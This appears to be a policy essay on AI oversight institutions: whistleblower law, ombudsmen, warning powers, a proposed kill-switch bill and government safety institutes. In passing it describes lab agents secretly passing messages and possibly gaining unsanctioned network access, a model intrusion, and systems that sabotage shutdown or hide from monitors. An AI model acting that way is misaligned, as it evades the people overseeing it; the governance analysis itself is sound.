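An employee whom a lab punishes for making a report can sue. The employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A court can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other staff from reporting.

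Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports and responses every quarter, except for anyone the report accuses. From 2027 the attorney general will publish yearly figures, without names, on the reports that office has reviewed. This could become the first public record of how often staff at frontier labs raise such concerns.

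SB 53's whistleblower protections have serious gaps. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law leaves out contractors and the companies that evaluate models, and it is unclear which employees are covered. A narrow reading would protect only part of a safety team, while a broad one would include everyone who works on information security. The law requires the internal channel only for covered employees. They can use it if they report in good faith, but they are protected from punishment only if they have reasonable cause, so one could use the channel properly, lose anonymity and have no claim under the new law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee could win more in damages. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law.

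The contractor in the invented case would get no protection from SB 53. An employee who saw OpenAI's agents using their message board in May 2026 might not have been protected either, because it would have been hard to show that notes on a software server gave reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths. The employee's best argument might have been that OpenAI was breaching its own published safety framework. A large lab is legally required to comply with its framework, and under California's older whistleblower law any employee can report a breach of the law to the government. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor such agents and was not doing so, the employee could have reported that without having to show a risk of catastrophe.

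The public can send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only about critical safety incidents, most of which involve deaths or injuries that have already happened. Officials there must review reports from labs but only "may" review those from the public, so they could legally ignore the hosting technician in the first section's example.

### Company channels and an outside hotline

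Some labs had promised their own reporting channels before SB 53. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after an outcry over exit agreements that could have cost former employees their shares if they criticised the company. In its safety policy of the same year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, with a route to the board for reports about the executive in charge of it. These channels are quick, and the people who run them understand the technology. But the company chooses who investigates and can decide that shipping on time matters more than a warning, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when the two employees raised concerns.

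In *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, September 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a channel outside the labs through which employees could discuss a worry confidentially with independent experts before deciding whether to make a formal report. The idea suits AI well because early worries are often half-formed. For example, an engineer might want to ask whether it is normal for agents to leave notes for each other, but would be unlikely to take that question to the attorney general.

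If a private group ran a hotline, its experts could not check callers' reports, because they would have no access to the lab's records. Callers could also lose their jobs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock also thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, which is understandable, since any group could call itself a safety organisation.

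SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, where they would be protected but might reach somebody who knows little about AI. A legislature could also protect employees who call a designated hotline staffed by AI experts, and require the staff to keep trade secrets confidential. Callers could then describe what they had seen without leaving out details an expert would need.

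### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI suspected a leak and began investigating after a September article about its new model, Astra. Astra's design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and had disappearing messages switched on.

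OpenAI wrote on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what each person had done. It had some reason to worry about leaks, because an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met had been arrested only weeks earlier.

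The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on 8 October, and in posts of their own:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job.
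- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- **Wang** says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

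Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI was punishing the openness it had just promised. In September Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had joined a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch runs an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, and one co-author, Alex Turner, has worked in a frontier lab, so they know the field well but are hardly neutral.

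OpenAI's account and the researchers' could both be largely true. People can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against employees who have caused it trouble. Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either account, because both leakers and careful security researchers use them. Nolan notes Bloomberg's report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If the report is right, it supports the company's account, but only the people involved know what the messages contained.

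Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to respond by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Members of the minority party cannot compel an answer, though in the week of the dismissals California's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents.

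An ombudsman with a right to see confidential records could have read the surviving messages and reported whether they contained secrets, without publishing any. The office could also have agreed in writing, before METR arrived, what Korbak was allowed to tell METR's staff. A written agreement would have protected OpenAI too, because a clear breach would have been easy to prove.

The dismissals may affect people who never worked with the three. The researchers fear that colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly, and anyone at the company who is thinking of calling a hotline has to consider that security staff might ask for their phone. A law that sets up an ombudsman should therefore forbid employers from asking who has contacted the office or searching for such messages.

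### Nine complaints at one site

An ombudsman can also see where complaints are coming from, which no single complainant can. In the fictional test against the Cylons, complaints cluster near the military leadership because infiltrators are most useful there. The same reasoning might apply to a lab where somebody is secretly misusing a model, or where agents are interfering with one team's work, although complaints also cluster by chance.

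Suppose an ombudsman covers 100 sites, each averaging three complaints a month. If complaints arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The chance of nine or more at one given site in a month is

P(9 or more) = 1 − e⁻³ × (3⁰/0! + 3¹/1! + … + 3⁸/8!) ≈ 0.4%

The chance that at least one of the 100 sites reaches nine is much higher:

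1 − (1 − 0.0038)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 32%

So the office would see a site with nine complaints in about one month out of three even if nothing was wrong anywhere. It could set a higher bar:

| Complaints in a month | Chance at one given site | Chance at one or more of 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 32% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 10% |
| 11 or more | 0.03% | 3% |
| 12 or more | 0.007% | 0.7% |

Real sites differ in how many complaints they usually get, which makes chance clusters even more common. If half the sites average one complaint a month and the other half average five, the overall average is still three, but at least one site will reach nine in about 97% of months. Complaints also may not be independent. A news story can prompt a dozen. One angry person can send five, so the ombudsman should count people instead of messages. People who work near the leadership may also complain more because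 they see more, so the ombudsman should compare a site with others like it.

A cluster of complaints is still evidence of a hidden problem. Suppose that in any month one site in 1,000 has a hidden problem that raises its average from three complaints to nine. Such a site would receive nine or more complaints in a month about 54% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary site, so a cluster raises the probability of a hidden problem from one in 1,000 to about one in eight. A second such month would make chance a poor explanation, but the complaints could still be due to a bullying manager or a new poster advertising the ombudsman.

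Public health officials have long experience with residents who report suspected cancer clusters. In *Cancer clusters in the USA*, Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 428 investigations of such reports over about 20 years. Only one investigation found a clear cause. Most of the residents who raised the alarm were probably right that several neighbours had cancer, but no one could find a common explanation for the cases.

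Dismissing clusters can be fatal, though. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, told the coroner that too many patients of another local doctor, Harold Shipman, were dying. An undertaker's family had noticed it too. Police investigated for a few weeks and dropped the case without checking whether Shipman had a criminal record, which he did. He killed three more patients before his arrest that September, and more than 200 over his career. Reynolds could not prove anything, but she had compared his patients' death rate with that of her own practice, which made her report much stronger than a simple count of deaths would have been.

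An ombudsman who finds nine complaints at a site should first read them for matching details. Three people separately mentioning the same unexplained account would justify a quick check, even if theirs were the only complaints that month, whereas nine complaints about parking, pay and a rude colleague would not. The check should use records that the complainants could not have influenced, such as access logs or bills, and the result should go to the monitoring body whatever it is.

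The people complained about also need protection. Even on the generous assumptions above, seven out of eight clusters would have no hidden threat behind them, and complaints partly reflect whom others find strange. In the Cylon story, the suspicious sign is having hardly any recorded past, which would also be true of many refugees. The ombudsman should start with checks that can clear people without naming them, and nobody should lose a job or a security clearance because of the number of complaints against them. Anyone a report will criticise should first see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. The office should delay this only briefly, and only if the person might destroy records or restart a dangerous system. If the checks find nothing, the office can keep the complaint for its statistics and delete the name.

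## How a recommendation becomes a decision

In the contractor's case, the executive who received the ombudsman's recommendation could reply that the lab would carry on as before. The ombudsman could then take the matter further only if the law had granted the power to do so.

A warning body can have six kinds of power, ranging from private advice, which the recipient can easily ignore, to a binding veto.

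| Power | What it adds | How it can fail | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Speed and frankness | The recipient does nothing, and nobody else knows | All three bodies, as a first step |
| Publication | Pressure from outsiders | The recipient waits for attention to fade, or the body exaggerates to get attention | Scenario unit |
| Act-or-explain duty | A written answer from a named person | The recipient gives vague reasons, or the body asks only for easy things | Scenario unit and ombudsman |
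| Pre-agreed trigger | No argument during the emergency | Someone waives the trigger or avoids measuring it | Monitoring body |
| Temporary stop | Time to find out what is happening | Officials keep renewing it, or use it against a company they dislike | Monitoring body |
| Veto | The final say | Its holders serve a company's interests, or dare not use it | A separate body |

### Private advice to one accountable official

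Private advice can include secrets and half-formed suspicions, so advisers can give it early. But recipients can ignore it, as Israel's army apparently did with the review office's notes of September 2023.

In the Oman Observer, Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed the weekly AI risks council partly to prevent this. Technical leaders from frontier labs would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about foreign models. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an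 emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president.

Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or law. CISA already ran something similar, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which rival companies shared threat information with the government. According to Easterly, that effort lacked "cadence and consequence", which the weekly meeting and the accountable official would supply.

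Naming one official is a good way to address shared responsibility, a problem on Clarke and Eddy's checklist. But the powers Easterly lists do not include ordering a lab to stop anything. Because the assessment would be classified, outsiders could not tell whether the official had ignored it. The labs would also help to assess their own incidents, and they could stop attending unless a law required them to. The government could easily fix part of this by having the official answer each assessment in writing and letting the congressional intelligence committees read both documents.

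*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a permanent office two years earlier. It divides the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding to it. Its account of escalation explains how good advice gets lost. In one scenario, a lab's new model speeds up AI research about tenfold. A junior official who hears of this might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why faster research is a security threat. Some of the lab's staff are worried but don't know whom to contact either.

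The proposed AI emergency preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to people at the labs, write response plans and alert the president's security advisers in an emergency. The plans might include simple flowcharts with contact details for the labs and the companies that supply their computing power. Regular drills would test whether those contacts respond. Wasil and colleagues also want auditors inside the labs and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency.

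They suggest the White House's pandemic preparedness office as a model. Congress created that office by law, but it had reportedly lost almost all its staff by 2025, and the right to alert the president is worth little without staff to use it.

### Making the recipient answer

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has the longest useful record of an act-or-explain duty. The EU created it after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers to the whole financial system that no single national supervisor could see. The board, which brings together central banks and supervisors, cannot give orders, but it can issue warnings about serious risks and recommendations for action on them. Recipients of a recommendation must tell the board, the European Parliament, the member governments and the European Commission what they did, or why they did nothing.

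The board decides case by case whether to publish. Publication helps get recipients to act, but news that a country's banks are weak could frighten their customers. An AI monitoring body would face the same choice whenever a public warning might reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers.

The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) counts four warnings and 30 recommendations up to December 2024. Three of the warnings were sets of letters about housing markets, sent to 18 countries in total. The countries tightened their rules, mostly by making banks hold more capital or by limiting how much home buyers could borrow. The board later judged that eight countries had done enough, sent recommendations to another eight, and put off a decision on the last two. Issuing warnings first is sensible because a country that responds well to a warning doesn't go on to receive a recommendation, which is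 the stronger measure.

By then the board had assessed compliance with 24 of its recommendations:

| Grade | Share of all grades |
|---|---|
| Complied | 61% |
| Largely complied | 16% |
| Partially complied | 3% |
| Did not act, but explained sufficiently | 20% |

The board had found only one clear case of non-compliance, which concerned the risk that banks and funds run short of cash when trading partners demand more collateral.

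These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The board's first vice-chair led the group that published them, and the graders come from the board's member institutions, so supervisors are largely grading their colleagues. Each grade also counts equally, however hard the task was. The ESRB's annual report for 2024 records that 94% of recipients fully complied with a request to name a contact point for cyber emergencies, which is much easier than restraining a housing boom. The same report gives Germany and Austria an overall grade of "fully compliant" on housing, although three of the six measures the board had asked for were missing. The assessors accepted the reasons for the omissions, perhaps rightly, but a high compliance rate does not mean that recipients did what the board asked. It also doesn't show what they would have done without a recommendation.

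The board's hardest case was a powerful recipient that did not want to act. In December 2021 it made four recommendations asking the European Commission to propose new rules for money market funds. Companies keep spare cash in these funds, and investors may all try to withdraw at once in a crisis. The Commission carried out one of the recommendations. ESRB's *Compliance report* (2025) found the Commission's reasons for leaving out the other three inadequate and graded it "materially non-compliant". The grade came more than three years after the request, and the board could impose no other penalty.

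Still, the duty probably achieves more than the grades show. The board's reviewers believe that some authorities act early to avoid receiving a recommendation, and that others welcome one because it helps them overcome political opposition at home. A lab's safety team might likewise welcome an outside demand for something its managers had refused. The board also decides by majority vote when it has to, so no country can block a warning about itself. Easterly's council would need a similar rule for the labs.

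For AI, the duty to answer suits a scenario unit best. Its recommendations, such as training bus drivers or drafting a legal power, take months to carry out, so a department can reasonably have 60 days to answer. The duty also suits an ombudsman, whose recommendations usually concern one employer. A monitoring body that has just found an escaped model would need an answer within hours, and it should not let the recipient's friends judge whether the answer is good enough.

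### The financial board's warning about AI

On 25 June 2026, the ESRB adopted a warning about AI, the fifth on its list of public warnings. The board had rated cyber risk "elevated" in March and raised the rating to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains how these models make software flaws more dangerous. People who find a flaw in widely used software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before making the flaw public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. The models will also find many more flaws. A bank that receives dozens of urgent fixes at once may have to choose between leaving itself open to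 attack and installing untested fixes that could bring down its own systems.

The EU's official journal published the warning on 16 July, the same day Hugging Face announced its intrusion. The board was mainly concerned about criminals and hostile states rather than a lab's own test.

The warning's likely effect is harder to see. The board addressed it to every EU institution and every member state, so each recipient can easily assume that another will deal with it. The board mostly asked supervisors to take the risk into account, and it promised to review the matter each quarter. Because this is a warning and not a recommendation, nobody has to act on it or explain why they haven't. The only firm deadline in the text comes from the European Central Bank, which had used its own supervisory powers to demand action plans from large banks by 31 October.

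### The EU's qualified alerts

A warning body without investigative powers can still be useful if it can prompt a body that has them to act. *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act gives this role to a scientific panel, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026.

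The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", the class with the strictest duties. The second ground is useful when a developer has not admitted that its model belongs in that class. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

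An alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the company. The panel can add information it has gathered itself. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may also demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

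Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "may" investigate after an alert from the scientific panel, but it can also do nothing, and the article does not require it to tell the panel why. The EU already requires recipients of recommendations from the European Systemic Risk Board to act on them or explain why they haven't. It could easily add the same duty here, with a deadline of a few days.

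The panel does not appear to have announced any alert by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how well the system works, since the panel is six months old and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been an awkward first case, because the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the EU market, and one of the two models was unreleased.

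### Triggers, and who can waive them

With a pre-agreed trigger, people have the argument on a calm day, as the asteroid network did when it set its 1% threshold.

Chatham House, a London think tank, wants governments to prepare emergency powers for AI that start automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a company's operations and contact other governments through agreed channels. Courts would set limits, and officials would have to disclose what they had done. Chatham House points to a 2016 treaty amendment that cut the use of HFCs, a group of industrial gases. Negotiators moved fast because a full draft had been ready for years. A monitoring body could similarly keep a draft order on file, complete except for the lab's name.

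People can get around a trigger by not measuring the condition that sets it off, or by waiving it, as Lawrence Mulloy did with NASA's launch constraint over the O-rings. A trigger is little stronger than advice when the person who wants to go ahead can waive it.

NASA learned this properly only after a second accident. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers did not get them, partly because foam had hit shuttles many times before without disaster. On 1 February, the damaged wing failed as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven people on board died.

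The official investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. NASA later reorganised the system around its field centres, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and crew health. The specialists have their own funding. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, the dispute can go up the chain as far as the head of the agency.

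The new system faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery although foam could still break away from parts of the tank. At the final review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their position as "no-go". The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came home safely.

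Unlike before the Challenger launch, the safety officials' objection reached the head of the agency in writing. Griffin had to reject it openly and defend his decision to reporters, so the one person who could overrule NASA's engineers was under something close to an act-or-explain duty. One could still call this a failure, since the shuttle flew anyway. Its safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even a launch that is too risky will usually end safely.

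A lab could copy this without any new law. The head of safety would have to sign off before a new model got access to the internet. Only the chief executive could override a refusal, and would have to do so in writing and send a copy to the monitoring body.

### Stopping a model for a few days

A temporary stop is useful when the evidence is worrying but unclear, such as after a first, unconfirmed alarm. A law could let a monitoring body's duty officer order the stop without the lab's agreement.

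The US government has already used a blunt version. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that the Hugging Face intrusion helped to publicise, would set up an orderly procedure:

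1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate step, which could range from suspending certain accounts to shutting the system down.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns users. The department checks that it has complied and reports to Congress.
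4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A covered incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It could also involve a system that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

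The procedure is quick and gives the company a fair hearing afterwards, but the bill has several weaknesses as a way to act on warnings. The secretary can issue an order only once an incident has occurred, so strong evidence from a monitoring body that one was coming would not be enough. This weakness is less serious because some of the listed incidents, such as hiding from a monitor, would be early signs of something worse. A bigger problem is that the bill excludes structured tests, which would have left out all of the summer's best-known incidents. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would leave out a new model, although the secretary could change the definition.

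The fine may also be too small. A lab that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it could pay a fine of $20 million a day and keep running. The attorney general could ask a court to intervene, but that would take time.

The bill also sets no end date for an order, so a "temporary" stop could last indefinitely. A government might use this against a company that had annoyed it. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The judge found that the department was retaliating against Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. A stop would be much harder to misuse if it expired after seven days and officials could renew it only with new evidence.

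The bill's sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

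### Should anyone have a veto?

Supporters of a veto can argue that decision-makers under pressure may override advice. Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers before the Challenger launch, and OpenAI's executives reportedly put shipping dates ahead of two employees' warnings. Without a veto, an adviser has to persuade decision-makers every time, despite their concerns about a deadline or an election.

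A veto also shifts the burden of proof. If someone can refuse permission, a lab has to make a convincing case for safety before it goes ahead, rather than its engineers having to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers tried to do.

Critics object that a few unelected officials could hold back a model that would have helped millions of patients, and that voters could not remove them. Legislators can meet much of this objection by writing narrow grounds for a refusal, letting companies challenge it in court, and letting an elected leader override it in writing. An override weakens the veto, but as with Discovery, everyone knows who took the risk.

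Capture is a harder problem. If one refusal can cost a lab billions of dollars, labs will try hard to influence the people who decide. Many of the experts who understand frontier models have worked for a lab or hope to, and an expert with friends at one lab might be tempted to delay a rival. Banning decision-makers from lab jobs for some years after they leave the role would help, but it would also put off good candidates. Publishing the reasons for each decision would let outsiders spot a pattern of favouritism, though perhaps only after several bad decisions.

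The most serious objection to a veto is that it could make a warning body keep quiet. Under the rule for when action is justified, a body that could only close data centres should often do nothing about a weak alarm. It might also say nothing, since a warning would lead people to ask why it had not used its power. Engineers might stop confiding in someone who could halt their project.

Its staff would also have personal reasons for caution. In September 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew because it did not trust the thrusters. The capsule landed safely, and the two astronauts, who had planned to stay about eight days, spent about nine months in orbit. NASA's decision was sensible on the evidence it had, but anyone who stops something expensive has to expect that, fairly often, the failure they feared will not happen.

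It is best to give the veto to a body separate from the advisers, as the Artificial Futures framework does, so that the advisers can raise a weak suspicion without stopping anything. That body would hear the warning, the lab's answer and any other evidence before deciding.

Even then, a veto can only block actions, and many of the failures in the record were failures to act. A veto could not have fixed New Orleans' shortage of bus drivers, for example, so a government that created a veto would still need an act-or-explain duty.

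A narrow veto makes most sense for irreversible steps. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company cannot "unrelease" a model's weights once it has published them, and a temporary stop would come too late. If a lab gives a model internet access for a supervised test, it can usually disconnect the model again, so a short stop and a duty to explain should normally be enough.

### What a usable recommendation contains

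All of these powers work badly if the recommendation is vague or inconsistent, as it was in the 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters on the booster seals. The recipient of a good recommendation can tell within a minute what to do and by when.

The example below is an invented recommendation that a monitoring body could have sent OpenAI on 27 June 2026, after the alert about agents scanning the research network.

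| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The manager who can stop the test, by name |
| Action | Pause all ExploitGym runs and keep the server's records |
| Deadline | 6 p.m. today |
| Evidence for | Agents that should work separately are leaving each other messages |
| Evidence against | The test may allow this, and nobody has checked |
| Probability | About 5% that the agents have access nobody gave them; the pause is worthwhile above 1% |
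| Cost | Two or three days' delay to the test |
| What would end it | Somebody explains the messages and confirms that the network is sealed |
| If the answer is no | Written reasons to the chief executive and the monitoring body by the same deadline |

Staff often leave out evidence against their recommendation because they fear it will weaken their case. Including it makes the recommendation more credible and helps the recipient see what to check first. Stating the condition for ending the pause is just as useful, because a manager can accept a delay of a few days far more easily than an open-ended one, and because it prevents the monitoring body from quietly finding new reasons to continue.

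The last row prevents the most common way of ignoring a warning, which is to leave it unanswered. The monitoring body should file the recommendation and the reply together. If the manager refuses, the file will help the body set a better threshold next time if the refusal proves right, and will give investigators a written record to use instead of people's memories if it proves wrong.

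## Placing the bodies in a government, a lab or outside both

The invented recommendation to OpenAI assumes that the monitoring body had enough access to hear about the security alert the same day, and enough independence for its staff to write to the chief executive without worrying about their jobs. A warning body's access and independence depend largely on whether it is in a government, in a lab or outside both.

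### What independence and access consist of

A body is independent if the people it warns cannot appoint or dismiss its leaders, set its budget, choose its staff or approve its reports. It may have only some of these protections. For example, a professor with a permanent post is hard to dismiss, but a lab that funds the professor's research can still stop funding it.

Access covers systems, records, people and secrets. An evaluator might question a model for weeks without seeing the server records of what it did, or might see the records but not be allowed to ask an engineer what they mean. Secrets include a lab's unreleased designs and a government's intelligence about foreign models.

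A monitoring body often loses some independence as it gains access, because access is usually a favour. A lab will typically show an unreleased model only to outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement, which limits what they can publish, and it may not invite them back if they embarrass the lab. The strongest outside evaluators "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. Long contact can also make people less critical. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim what its supervisors had got wrong. He reported that they had become too deferential to the banks they supervised.

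A law can give a body more access and more independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the plant's owner cannot refuse them entry. The inspectors work for the commission, which reassigns them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

| | Government office | Team inside a lab | Outside group |
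|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By a minister, or by parliament if the law says so | By the lab's executives or board | By its own trustees |
| Money | A public budget that politicians can cut | The lab's | Donations, fees or an endowment |
| Staff | Civil service pay and slow hiring | Well paid, often partly in the lab's shares | Free to hire, but often short of computing power |
| Publication | Often needs clearance | Needs the lab's approval | Free, except for what it has agreed to keep confidential |
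| Protection from dismissal | Good only if a law provides it | Weak | Good, but a lab can end the arrangement |
| Systems and records | By agreement, or by right if a law provides it | Nearly everything | Whatever the lab offers |
| People | Mostly formal meetings | Daily contact | Often only staff the lab has approved |
| Secrets | The state's, and some of the lab's | The lab's | Few |

### The American institute's three names

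The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government, test models under voluntary agreements and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That focus is a poor fit for early warning, which is partly about risks that nobody has demonstrated yet.

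CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days in April, according to a letter from Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. Khanna writes that many people blame the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that NIST's director would fill in and that it expected to name a successor within weeks. By November it had not named one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

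The White House also restricted CAISI's work. In May the centre announced agreements with three major AI companies. CNN reported that the White House had it delete the announcement, stop communicating with the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies. *What Should Be Done*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, refers to reports of a "stop-work order".

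On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build classified tests of models' ability to attack computers. NIST would only be consulted, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

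The pause was partial. NIST's website carries CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In July CAISI also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A government may find it easier to publish the weaknesses of a rival country's models than those of its own companies' models, although two cases are thin evidence for that. Members of both parties have objected to the pause. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

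In September the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the executive order described in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026). The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as before, apart from the new term "super intelligence". On 30 September NIST (2026) listed the team that assesses frontier models as not hiring.

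ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two anonymous former officials also said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the president's attention will bring money.

The centre already had little money, and within one year it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Wallsten (2026) had argued in March, in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, that government bodies are politically fragile. He had a reason to stress this because he was proposing an alternative outside government, but events in the following months supported his argument.

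### Britain's institute has friends instead of a law

AISI has little more legal protection than the American institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so a minister could reorganise it much as Lutnick reorganised that one. Its name also changed in 2025, from "Safety" to "Security".

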